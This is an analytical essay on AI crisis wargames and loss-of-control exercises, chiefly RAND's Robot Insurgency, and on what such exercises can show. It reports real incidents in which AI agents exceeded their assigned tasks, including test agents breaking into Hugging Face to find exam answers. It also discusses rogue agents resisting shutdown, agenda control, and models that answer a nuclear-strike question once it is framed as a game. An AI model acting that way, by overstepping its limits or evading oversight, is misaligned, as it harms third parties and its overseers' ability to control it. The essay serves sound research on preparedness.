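Researchers therefore need experiments, rather than a new definition of wargaming, to find out whether models can predict people. They could start with AI emergencies, because RAND has notes from many sessions with human players. They could give models the same briefing for Robot Insurgency and see whether the models disagree over the same questions as the human players. The test would need a scenario whose results RAND hasn't published, since a model might repeat what it had read. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded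 Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

Several uses of language models don't require them to resemble people. Before inviting officials, organisers can have models play a scenario many times to look for contradictions in the briefing or a move that always wins. These are flaws in the scenario whether a person or a model finds them. Panda and Reddie also suggest using models to draft scenario updates, prepare answers to players' questions and sort the notes from debriefings.

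Models can also suggest options, as the CIA's players found. A person can judge a suggestion on its merits, so it doesn't matter whether an official would have thought of it. But if every team consults the same model, they may all get the same suggestions, and the game could have less variety than it would without the model.

The case for model-only games is strongest when officials may one day ask those models for advice, because the study is then about the models themselves. Payne's results suggest testing a model with and without a deadline, since one that looks restrained without a deadline may be less restrained under one. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) varies whether the prompt describes a threat to the nation's survival.

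The wording of a question can also affect whether a model answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same decision in different languages. Several, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the researchers presented it as a move in an academic game. A model's choice in a game may therefore differ from its answer to an official who asks directly.

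Such findings also go out of date when a company replaces its model. League and Dawson want to study fixed copies of models on local computers, but that would exclude the most advanced commercial models, which may be the ones officials consult.

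## Where do the exercises assume that people control AI, and does the assumption hold?

Designers usually decide before play begins how much control people have over the AI. The rules may treat AI as something a team owns, or the cast may include no one to play it. Players add their own assumptions, such as that a shutdown order will work or that a government has the authority, information and staff to carry out their recommendations. One of these assumptions can be dropped in an exercise while the others remain. In Robot Insurgency, nobody controls the AI agents, but the committee mostly expects its orders to reach people who can obey them.

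### AI that belongs to a team

In Intelligence Rising, an invention belongs to the team that researched or stole it, and a dice roll at the end determines whether it is safe. In RAND's Tsunami, national leaders develop AGI and build it into their societies. Breakwater, a newer RAND game, is also about states competing for AI. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the game explores when the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry, by hacking or military force, to protect a lead or slow a rival down.

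Assuming that the winner controls its AI is a sensible simplification for a question about war. If the AI might also turn on its owner, organisers could not easily tell whether players attacked because they feared the rival or the AI. But the assumption can make winning look too valuable. Suppose a team values winning the race at 100 points, losing it at 0, an agreed pause at 40 and a catastrophe at minus 100, and has an even chance of winning. If whichever side wins is certain to control its AI, racing is worth 50 points on average, more than the pause. If the winner has only an even chance of controlling it, racing is worth minus 25, much less than the pause. Two players with the same values can therefore give opposite advice because one of them assumes control, which may be part of why the players in Two Moonshots disagreed about bargaining with Beijing.

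Ownership also becomes harder to define as AI does more of the work. A commenter on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, Steven Veld's story about rival systems, asked how AIs take over direct control of computers and factories from companies. The commenter doubted that today's ways of getting more computing power, or of sabotaging a competitor, would last more than a few further doublings. Games don't define this transfer either. If an AI runs a team's factories, negotiates its contracts and writes its security software, the facilitator still adds the results to the team's score and has no rule for when to stop.

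### Nobody in the AI's seat

Robot Insurgency has a rogue AI but no AI player. The agents in the second briefing never communicate, so the players had to guess their goals. Smith and colleagues report that players wanted to understand better what might motivate a rogue AI, partly to work out how to talk to it.

A person playing the AI could have responded to the committee by offering to leave hospitals alone in exchange for a data centre, lying about how far the agents had spread, or staying silent because silence was working. The committee would then have had to decide whether to bargain and what to believe. In the sessions where somebody does play the AI, its hidden goals make safety tests hard to interpret. In Optimal China, the AIs won largely by giving people advice. A briefer could have described that ending to players only if the scenario's writer had already thought of it.

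Having a person play the AI creates a different bias. Someone asked to play a dangerous AI has a reason to act dangerously, because a session in which the AI follows instructions would be dull. Organisers could reduce this bias by giving the AI player an ordinary job, such as passing a test or keeping a service running, and no secret ambition. The player would still have to choose how far to go to get the job done, and the other players would have to notice what the AI was doing.

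### What the Robot Insurgency committees ordered

Smith and colleagues published the results of the four Robot Insurgency runs in October 2025. They built the scenario to study the danger of a large cyberattack that somebody carries out with AI together with the danger of an AI that acts on its own. They reasoned that a rogue AI would have to act through computer networks, at least at first. They acknowledge that nobody knows how a loss of control would happen, and say they emphasised it because the harm could be very large.

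The first briefing describes the 26 deaths in Los Angeles and includes an invented intelligence assessment of similar attacks around the world. The committee learns only in the second briefing that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible, so its advice in the first turn depended on whom the players suspected. The last column of the table lists the likely consequences of a wrong guess, which are inferred rather than reported by the players.

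| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | Cost if the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to deter China around Taiwan | Washington alienates a government whose help it needs |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, with China in it if possible | The attacker may be sitting in the coalition, or no group exists to fight |
| Rogue AI | Work with China at once to lock down networks | Washington may reveal its defences to the attacker |

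Washington can't easily confront Beijing while asking for its help, and identifying the most likely suspect isn't enough to choose between the two. If wrongly confronting China would do three times as much damage as wrongly cooperating with it, the committee should confront China only when it is more than 75 per cent sure that China is guilty. At 60 per cent, it should still cooperate, even though it thinks China probably did it. Real players knew neither the odds nor the damage each mistake would do, and they said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

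Players in all four runs wanted a private channel to Beijing about rogue AI to be in place before any crisis. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) argues that such cooperation is possible because neither country alone could manage a crisis that autonomous agents had set off. Its main precedent is a November 2024 agreement between the two countries' leaders that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That agreement required little of either side and did not depend on knowing who had attacked whom. A private channel would let Washington explain its troop movements while it asked for help, but Beijing would still have to believe the explanation.

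In every run, players also wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the United States could do so on a large scale. Many of their doubts arose in the first turn, before anyone had told them about a rogue AI. They did not know which machines were most at risk, and some of the companies whose help they would need were abroad. A machine that an attacker had taken over might ignore a shutdown command, so some players wanted a physical switch built into each machine. Two groups that worked backwards from the crisis worried about security and civil rights, because a hacker or an abusive government could also use a switch that lets officials stop every car.

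When players considered power stations and other essential services, they didn't know what to disconnect first. They used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, but it covers most of what a country needs to function, so it gave them little help in setting priorities. They also asked how the emergency measures would affect everyone else. Disconnecting a power grid might protect it from the agents but leave hospitals without power.

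The AI agents made all of this worse in the second turn. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so widely. If the agents occupied 100,000 machines, a shutdown cleared 99 per cent of them, and the remaining 1,000 doubled in number every day, they would be back to 100,000 in less than a week, roughly the time between the two briefings. Players still wanted to counterattack, with ideas ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Some players in every run also wanted to keep developing AI during the emergency because they expected to need it for defence, but a government can't easily rely on AI while shutting it down everywhere.

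All four groups recommended actions that required close coordination with companies, allies and civil society, but only one pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks too. The other three may have doubted that the AI would obey them, but they did not discuss whether their orders would get through. Two groups considered asking citizens to help. Some players wanted people to destroy dangerous machines as a kind of civil defence, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

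In *Is AI becoming feral?*, Oxford researchers Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez warn that trying to control a technology that has slipped out of control can make it more dangerous. Their evidence is historical, such as the effect of the printing press on the Reformation, so it shows little about AI. The Robot Insurgency players had a more practical version of this worry, because they could name the services a shutdown would interrupt.

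Written scenarios also make assumptions about shutdowns. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the makers of the AI Agent-4 shut it down, but in Veld's sequel for the AI Futures Project, it resists. Neither story is evidence of whether a real company could shut down such an AI, but comparing them shows how much the happier ending depends on a single shutdown order working.

### Authority without information

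Agencies need information to carry out a president's orders, and the Robot Insurgency players realised that the owners and operators of the affected networks would hold most of the evidence about what the agents were doing. The committee therefore depended on private companies both to learn about the attack and to help stop it. Players in the FlowGPT exercises similarly depended on the developer. The government also had no rules of engagement for an opponent with no territory, army or leaders. After its economic games, RAND recommended that officials prepare playbooks for dealing with dominant AI firms, with measures ranging from information sharing to emergency intervention.

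Another exercise left open whether anybody had lost control. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation that the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, ran on 8 April 2025 alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Teams played US departments and agencies, such as the State Department and the CIA, and foreign actors, including China. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Later updates added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and a hint that China might have achieved AGI.

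Robot Insurgency's players eventually learn the truth, but the institute's players had to decide how much to do about an incident that might have been a false alarm. Acting quickly could mean seizing or disabling a working laboratory unnecessarily, and might help China if the hint about its progress was true. Waiting could let an AI spread. According to the institute, the teams struggled with how to check the intelligence and contain the incident, what response would be proportionate, and what the law and ethics allowed.

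One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and that writing one to cover every case seemed impossible. The organisers concluded that existing crisis response methods may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI emergencies. The evidence is thin, since it consists of the organisers' judgement and one participant's comment. The participants had also begun the session by discussing the institute's research on AI risks, which would have made them more alert to an AI explanation.

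The institute's later report *AI Loss of Control Risk* addresses how to notice a loss of control. It applies a method that intelligence agencies call indications and warning, in which analysts choose in advance the signs that an event may be approaching and then watch for them. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, call for emergency protocols for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI. A protocol would have saved the Washington teams time, but it would still need to specify how strong the evidence must be before anybody acts.

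RAND's combined report on loss of control focuses more on institutions than on machines. Two of its five scenarios are about energy, one in Europe and one in Korea, and the other three are Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. It does not include Robot Insurgency, a scenario in which rogue agents certainly caused the attack. The aim was to find out what players would want to prepare before a loss of control, which decisions would matter most once it began, and which playbooks would help.

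RAND's broad definition of the danger, which includes lost legitimacy and economic collapse, also appears in its separate report on economic disruption. The breadth is justified because a government that has lost the public's trust, or can't pay its staff, may be unable to restrain an AI that engineers could still switch off. But it also makes the results harder to apply, because a playbook that helps ministers keep the power on and calm the public may do nothing to stop an AI that ignores its operators. Anyone who wants to use the recommendations to stop such an AI should check which of the five scenarios prompted each one.

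### Losing control without a crisis

Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the Robot Insurgency report, has argued that people might lose control without any dramatic moment. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026, reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire), he discusses how people could gradually give up their decisions, which he modelled with the RAND mathematician Alvin Moon. Organisations may automate people out of a decision, or AI systems may in effect join the group that makes it. Boudreaux thinks the subtlest possibility is "agenda control", where people still choose but an AI determines which options they see.

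Agenda control could easily happen in a RAND exercise, because the committee discusses courses of action that its imaginary staff has prepared. If an AI had cut twenty options down to five, the players would still debate and choose freely, but they would never learn about the other fifteen. An organiser could test this by giving one group the full list and another a list without any option that restricts AI, then seeing whether the second group asked what was missing.

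CIGI's exercise with the Canadian government treated the gradual displacement of people from decisions as a danger, separate from a rogue superintelligence. Two-hour crisis games are poorly suited to studying it, because each handover of a decision to AI may be reasonable by itself, and players who see only one will probably approve it. A game that covers ten years could let them see the combined effect. Boudreaux suggests watching trends, such as how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one system handles.

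### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity exam broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers. The Hindustan Times reports that the agents were in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own company on 19 July. OpenAI called the agents' actions an unintended result of their attempts to solve the test. Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell says the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

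Other incidents caused less harm. On 9 October, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions during tests and everyday internal use, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. It said the effects were minimal, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. The same article describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the developers' filters against hacking were off. On 28 July, the institute noticed unusual data transfers, stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, and found no harm outside the tests.

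These events bear on all four assumptions. OpenAI owned its agents and had set their task, but they still went beyond it. A game that uses one roll to decide whether AI is safe or unsafe cannot represent a system that breaks into another company to finish its assigned job. The agents did not need malicious motives to do this, which supports giving an AI player an ordinary goal.

The shutdown evidence is more reassuring than the games. Once the British institute noticed the problem, its staff stopped it quickly. Noticing was harder, since OpenAI detected the activity six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. Robot Insurgency avoids that difficulty by telling players at the start that an attack has happened. But the British institute was running its own tests on machines it could isolate, and nothing in these accounts suggests that its agents resisted shutdown. Its success is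 weak evidence that people could stop an AI that has spread to strangers' computers and tries to avoid being shut down.

Eurasia Review suggests a useful test for military systems. A logistics officer suspends an AI's authority to redirect shipments, and the main screen confirms the order. But another program, to which the AI had delegated some work, keeps changing the shipments until it is too late to cancel them safely. Control has failed in that operation whether or not the AI intended to disobey. A facilitator could tell a committee that its shutdown has worked, then reveal in the next turn that one process kept running, so that players learn to ask how they know an order took effect.

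The companies and a government institute that tests AI discovered and investigated these incidents themselves, so nobody had to convene a committee of ministers. Some institutions have responded by checking how well they control their own systems. The Hindustan Times says that several American banks are reportedly restricting what their AI agents can access and reviewing how to stop them, and that India's central bank has proposed that people should be able to override or switch off financial firms' AI models. A bank can restrict its agents because it can find out which ones it runs, whereas the government in Robot Insurgency would first have to find out which robots were in the country.

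People disagree about whether the 2026 incidents count as loss of control. Russell says they do. OpenAI's agents also arguably met the UN scientific panel's definition for a few days, since it requires only that people be unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. But Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that some definitions, including the one in the International AI Safety Report, require that people have no clear way to regain control, while the European Union's code of practice for AI developers does not imply that the loss is irreversible. The stricter definition helps to explain why the safety report's 2026 edition, as cited in The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), found early signs of the relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control.

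Stix and colleagues compare cases by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. "Deviations" do some harm but are fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. On this scale the 2026 incidents look like deviations. Robot Insurgency's first turn, with 26 deaths and failures across the country, is closer to a bounded loss of control, and its second turn could become either bounded or strict. No real event has yet required the decisions that its players had to make.

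Reports of deviations have become common. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that tracks such incidents, counted an average of 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. The figure may be rising partly because more people now look for and report them.

### What a stipulated disaster can show

Robot Insurgency can't show that people would lose control of AI, because its designers wrote the loss of control into the second briefing. The agents would escape in every run, so repeating the scenario wouldn't show how likely an escape is. The exercise also can't show that a shutdown would fail once the agents had spread, because the designers decided how far they had spread.

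The scenario can still show what depends on control. Major General Grierson's game of 1905 assumed a war between Germany and France, yet it exposed a shortage of ships that staff officers could confirm. Robot Insurgency produced some claims that officials can check in much the same way, whether or not an AI ever escapes. For example, they can find out whether the government has a record of the robots in use, whether anyone has the power to order a company to disable them, and whether a secure line to Beijing exists for this purpose.

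The players' first-turn doubts about a shutdown are therefore better evidence than their second-turn judgement that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They raised the doubts when the attacker could still have been a foreign army or a criminal gang, and based them on what they knew about companies, imported machines and their own agencies. The second-turn judgement mainly shows that they accepted the briefing.

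Stipulating a disaster also helps people prepare for it without agreeing on how likely it is. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that AI agents escape in some period, and a 50 per cent chance that the government then fails to contain them. The chance of both is 2 per cent. Better plans that cut the chance of failed containment to 25 per cent would halve the overall risk to 1 per cent, and they would also halve it if the chance of escape were 0.4 per cent. But how much money to spend on the plans depends on the chance of escape, which the exercise cannot estimate.

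Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center use similar reasoning in a "pre-mortem" that supposes a large AI-enabled terrorist attack has happened and works back to its likely causes. One of them, Stephen Casper, told the Harvard Gazette that they hoped to help prevent such an attack or, if one happened, to speed up an informed discussion about preventing another. The group expects the AI involved to be either an open-weight model or a poorly protected commercial one, which gives companies and governments something to work on now.

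RAND's exercises can answer the question of whether officials know what information and powers they would need. Girven makes a larger claim, that the exercises test whether society can maintain control as AI speeds up. He draws on the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who argued that powerful systems need feedback to stay under control. But the exercises don't test control of AI, because they include no AI that participants could lose control of.

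### Designers who expect the worst

An exercise may make control of AI impossible because its designers worry about AI, or assume control because they haven't thought about the problem. In March 2025, around the time RAND began running Robot Insurgency, it told American lawmakers that an AGI might "break out of the box" and act independently on the world stage. In the worst case, The Washington Times (2025) reports, the AGI might resist being switched off. Two months later, in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre, who directs the division responsible for the exercises, said he worried that the government was not well prepared for AGI, though he declined to predict when or whether it would arrive. In Robot Insurgency, players faced an AI that had broken out, and they found the government unprepared.

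The funding raises a similar concern. Open Philanthropy, the investor Jaan Tallinn and other donors who pay for work on catastrophic AI risk helped to fund Robot Insurgency. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations, but donors could still affect which questions researchers have the money to ask. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI for dangerous behaviour, go further than RAND. They argue that society will very probably face a threat of losing control of AI at some point, because even an AI with the right goals can malfunction.

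But the same RAND centre also made Tsunami and Breakwater, with money from RAND supporters, and those games focus on how states develop AI and compete over it, so the designers' worries can't be the whole explanation. The question a game is meant to answer also matters. A team that wants to know how officials would respond to a rogue AI has to include one, while a team studying attacks between states has good reason to leave it out. The results become misleading when someone uses them to answer a different question, for instance by citing Robot Insurgency to show that AI will escape or Breakwater to show that the country with the lead will control what it builds.

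Designers could let the players' decisions affect whether people keep control of AI. For later runs of Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues are considering faster attribution, better-protected infrastructure and ready-made playbooks. They could also add a version in which the precautions taken in the first turn contain some of the agents. In League and Dawson's game between language models, a crisis that had ended peacefully turned nuclear when they gave Red an explicit goal and changed nothing else. A similar change to Robot Insurgency would show how much of the players' advice depends on the shutdown failing. If groups whose shutdown works still ask for a list of the country's robots and a private line to Beijing, those requests do not depend on the designers' assumption that it fails.

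## How far can the results be trusted, and do governments act on them?

RAND could run Robot Insurgency in two versions, one where the shutdown works and one where it fails, and compare the players' advice. How much it learned would depend on how many groups played each version and how closely the players resembled the officials who would face a real emergency. Most AI exercises are weak on both points. Sound findings also help only if somebody acts on them, and governments often failed to act on the findings of pandemic exercises held before 2020.

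### Players, stakes and scripts

People who take part in a rehearsal of an AI emergency usually think one could happen, which can bias results in either direction. The players in Intelligence Rising were already worried about AI, so the leading teams' refusal to delay deployment is more telling. In RAND's committees, a mixture of analysts and officials with an interest in AI concluded that the government should know more about AI. Budget officials might have asked what the government would have to give up to pay for that.

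Low stakes can also make players either more reckless or more cautious than real leaders. Players in Intelligence Rising face few consequences, so they probably take more risks than a president would. In Two Moonshots, a player who recommends giving up part of the American lead never has to defend the decision to Congress, which makes caution easier too. Organisers can often guess the direction of the error by asking which real consequences the game leaves out.

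RAND's fixed script reduces the error that facilitators can introduce, because they have less influence over events than those in Intelligence Rising, who rule on every action. But every RAND group works from the same guesses by the scenario's writers. If the writers misjudged how quickly rogue AI agents could spread, every run will repeat the mistake, and the groups' agreement will look like confirmation.

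### What four runs or 43 can rule out

An event that never happens in four runs of a game may be impossible, but it may also be common. If it happens in 53 per cent of such games, each run has a 47 per cent chance of passing without it, so the chance of four such runs is 0.47⁴, or about 5 per cent, and it is smaller at higher rates. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, four runs without the event therefore rule out only rates above 53 per cent.

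For any number of runs *n*, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The table applies it to exercises of different sizes.

| Runs in which something never happened | Highest true rate that fits, at 95% confidence | Exercise with that many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | Robot Insurgency |
| 6 | 39% | Two Moonshots |
| 10 | 26% | Viral Uplift |
| 43 | 7% | Intelligence Rising |

Organisers would need 59 runs without the event to get the limit below 5 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to events that occur in every run. Players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency wanted a private channel to Beijing, but that result is consistent with only 47 per cent of such groups wanting one.

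Intelligence Rising looks much stronger. If no leading team in 43 games accepted the offer to delay, the true rate of acceptance should be below about 7 per cent. But that calculation assumes that the result of one game has no connection with the result of another. The 43 games shared three facilitators, and many of the players came from the same circles. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also noticed that players arrived knowing more about AI risk as the years passed, so the early and late games drew on different kinds of player.

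Statisticians correct for this by estimating how many independent runs would carry the same information. If a tenth of the variation between games came from who was running them, and three facilitators each ran a third of the games, the 43 games would be equivalent to about 18 independent ones. The limit would then rise from 7 to 15 per cent. If the facilitator determined the result entirely, the games would be equivalent to only three independent runs, and the limit would be 63 per cent. The true limit is probably much nearer 15 than 63 per cent, but nobody has measured how much the facilitator affects the result.

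More runs would narrow these limits but would not make the game more realistic. After a thousand games of Intelligence Rising, organisers would know very precisely how often a leading team delays, but they would still have to argue that a real company behaves like the team.

### Does role-play predict what people do?

Researchers can't yet check AI games against large AI emergencies, because none has happened. Forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong have checked role-play against other kinds of real conflicts, such as strikes, takeovers and a dispute over a river.

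In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) gave people disguised or little-known conflicts and a list of possible endings. Some judged which ending was most likely. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same, drawing on any relevant expertise. Others role-played the conflict. For a nurses' pay strike, groups of five played two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Each player read about their role before reading about the dispute. The group then negotiated, usually for 45 minutes to an hour, and picked the listed ending that matched its settlement. Eighteen of the 22 groups chose the ending that had actually occurred.

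Commentators suggested that Green had picked conflicts that didn't suit game theory. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of the kinds game theorists had tried to predict. One was the 1975 dispute in which Syria held back the Euphrates and Iraq prepared for war. Nine of the ten student groups that played it reached the real outcome, in which Syria released water. Green also asked 77 people, mostly academics, students and managers, how accurate they expected each method to be. The table gives the results for all eight conflicts.

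| Method | Accuracy people expected | Actual accuracy | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing from the list | – | 28% | – |
| Students judging alone | 30% | 31% | 354 |
| Game theorists | 50% | 31% | 101 |
| Students role-playing | 40% | 62% | 105 |

Role-players predicted outcomes more accurately than game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. A single role-play was wrong more than a third of the time, which is a good reason not to rely on one session of any exercise. When Green took the most common ending among the role-plays of each conflict, it was right for seven of the eight, compared with three for the game theorists.

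Interaction between players seems to matter more than empathy for accurate predictions. *Role Thinking* describes a test in which 27 naval postgraduates and 103 undergraduates imagined themselves in each party's position, without acting anything out. Their predictions were right 31 and 33 per cent of the time, respectively. Groups who played the same nine conflicts against one another were right 60 per cent of the time. An analyst who predicts Beijing's next move in a briefing is doing what the naval students did, however well informed the analyst is, so the result favours games in which a separate team plays China.

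These studies have weaknesses. They cover only eight conflicts, and for six of them the list of possible endings was compiled after the real one was known, which could have made the right answer easier to recognise. Green found no sign that the game theorists had built formal models, so the studies test game theorists more than game theory. Participants may also have done what the experimenters hoped. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, responded that the game theorists had more reason to do well, because they had volunteered and given their names, while many students were simply taking part in class.

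Armstrong is not a neutral judge of this research, because four of the six original conflicts came from his earlier work and he later published with Green. He expected reviewers to reject the first study, so with the journal editor's permission he told Green in advance that it would be published if Green answered their concerns reasonably. He invited people who believe in game theory to repeat the work, and a successful replication by them would be stronger evidence than another by Armstrong and Green.

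The findings apply better to some parts of an AI scenario than to others. Every conflict had people on all sides, whose interests could be described on a page, and ended in one of three to six ways, usually after a single negotiation. Teams bargaining over a treaty in Intelligence Rising are in a fairly similar position, but someone playing an AI is not, because nobody can reliably describe the AI's goals or how well it plans.

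RAND's committees have no opponent, so they resemble a case that Armstrong and Green left out of their main comparison. Students played the board of a drug company deciding what to do about one of its products, and nobody played the customers. The students chose the real board's decision 76 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for people judging alone, though game theorists did better still. This is encouraging for committee exercises, but it is one case, and the students were working with the familiar interests of a company.

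Role-play may also be useful when its most common ending is wrong. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties between a forecasting institute and the publisher John Wiley, which ended with the contract collapsing. People judging alone had put the chance of collapse at 12 per cent. Agreement was still the more likely outcome in the role-plays, but they implied a 42 per cent chance of collapse, which would have justified precautions. Governments mostly want this kind of warning from AI exercises, because they can prepare for a bad outcome without believing it is the most likely one.

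### Wargames as experiments

An experimental wargame compares repeated runs that differ in only one way. It needs a comparison group that plays the unchanged version and players who are randomly assigned to versions. League and Dawson, writing in War on the Rocks, call such games "analytic" and say that most of the games they have reviewed under that name don't meet this standard. Few had run enough comparison games, properly accounted for bias, or tested whether their results could be due to chance.

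The method works with human players. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran a game with 580 players about a crisis between nuclear powers. They varied whether a team had a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. Fear of being vulnerable did not push teams to strike first, but confidence in their own cyber weapon made them more aggressive.

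In Cyber Surprise, players who were losing their access to Chinese networks wanted to "use it or lose it". RAND has no version of the game in which the access is secure, so it is unclear whether the deadline drove the players or simply having a weapon did. Changing one paragraph of the briefing to make the access secure would separate the two explanations.

No published exercise about an AI emergency appears to have done this with human players. Lamparth and colleagues came close with their 48 teams, but their crisis was a naval confrontation in which AI was one of the weapons. Epstein's game was about escaped AI agents and varied only the umpire, but its players' moves were scripted. RAND changed Robot Insurgency between runs, but these changes were not controlled comparisons.

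The main obstacle is the small number of groups. Suppose RAND ran a failed-shutdown version and a working-shutdown version with four groups each, and five of the eight groups asked for a register of the country's robots. Even if the version made no difference, all four failed-shutdown groups would be among those five about one time in 14. If the true rates were 80 per cent when the shutdown fails and 50 per cent when it works, organisers would need about 40 groups for each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. With thirteen players in each group, that means about a thousand people.

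RAND could run such an experiment. It reports hundreds of runs in total, so it has already found enough players for one, but it spread them over many scenarios. Other organisers could do it together by agreeing on one scenario and pooling their results.

### What the pandemic exercises found

Green's 2002 study opens with a case from 1999, when the New Zealand government was about to split up its electricity generator. Executives at a rival, Contact Energy, role-played the managers of the new companies to see how they would trade, but disregarded the results because they clashed with the executives' beliefs about the market. A manager told Green that the role-play "had already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost".

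Governments had more elaborate warnings about pandemics. From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise involving 19 federal agencies, 12 states and dozens of hospitals. In the scenario, travellers bring a new flu virus from China, and forecasters expect 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die. The department's draft report, which The New York Times published in March 2020, found that officials were unsure which agency was in charge. It concluded that the department had too little money and legal authority to lead, and that the country could not make enough protective equipment and medicine.

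Covid-19 reached the United States in January 2020, five months after the exercise ended. Hospitals ran short of masks. A task force under the vice president replaced the health department in leading the response, and in March the Federal Emergency Management Agency took over much of the work, so officials were still settling who was in charge during the emergency. Five months was too short to build a factory or pass a budget, so it would be unfair to blame the exercise's organisers for the shortage. But the national stockpile had handed out most of its best masks during the 2009 flu pandemic, and successive governments had not replaced them.

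Britain had longer to act on its exercise. In October 2016 about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a rehearsal of a severe flu pandemic. Its report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient" for such a pandemic, and made 22 detailed recommendations. According to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the government had completed eight of them by June 2020. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had drawn away many of the officials who should have done the rest.

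In response to the Cygnus exercise, ministers set up a board to improve readiness for flu, and officials drafted an emergency bill for a future pandemic. In March 2020 that draft became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within days. The bill was written because somebody had the job of writing it and could finish it without a large budget. Recommendations that needed money, or cooperation between departments with other priorities, fared worse.

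Cygnus also shows how a fixed scenario can leave a gap in a plan. Players joined in the seventh week of the outbreak, when the virus was already everywhere, so they practised coping with the sick and the dead but never had to decide whether to stop the spread. The Covid inquiry later criticised British planning for the same gap, and for preparing almost entirely for flu. Robot Insurgency's second briefing also begins after the AI agents have spread worldwide. Officials who based all their plans on it could prepare well for living with escaped agents but neglect the hours in which they might still contain them.

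### What governments have done about AI

No government appears to have publicly credited an exercise for any AI law, emergency plan or legal power. The record consists of reports and recommendations. After seven games, RAND's Societal Warfare report recommends that the government develop playbooks for AI incidents, which implies that nobody had yet written adequate ones. Canada's Privy Council Office helped run a full-day exercise whose visible product is a think tank's report. The British scenarios that Aldane described let officials test their policies, but a list of policies that changed after failing the test would be better evidence of influence.

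Some influence would go unrecorded. An official who attended Cyber Surprise may ask a better question in a meeting a year later, for example, without anyone noting why. The lack of recorded effects therefore doesn't prove that the exercises achieved nothing, though the possibility of unrecorded influence is no reason to assume it occurred.

RAND's emergency-preparedness proposals of July 2025 offer a way to check whether governments act on such work. Somani and colleagues found that governments and companies had no common way to recognise a loss of control over AI and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They proposed remedies for governments and AI developers, including regular exercises in which developers would practise raising the alarm. By October 2026 the United States had taken steps that resemble some of these remedies.

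| RAND's proposal, July 2025 | Nearest US step by October 2026 | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it | Federal guidance on AI agents that act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls | Covers training and testing only |
| Consider compulsory reporting of incidents | The same guidance tells developers to notify the government | Voluntary |
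| Share more information with governments | Government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release | Voluntary |
| Set protocols for when to escalate | Guidance on detecting, shutting down and containing unwanted behaviour | No public threshold for a national emergency |

The resemblance does not mean that RAND caused the changes. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the three federal agencies based their ten voluntary practices on existing rules for handling cyberattacks, the government's own experience of testing models and a workshop in May. The guidance also carries out part of the White House's AI plan of July 2025. The article does not list any exercise among these origins. The Robot Insurgency players wanted officials to write instructions before they were needed, and the agencies did so, but after agents had escaped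 from real tests.

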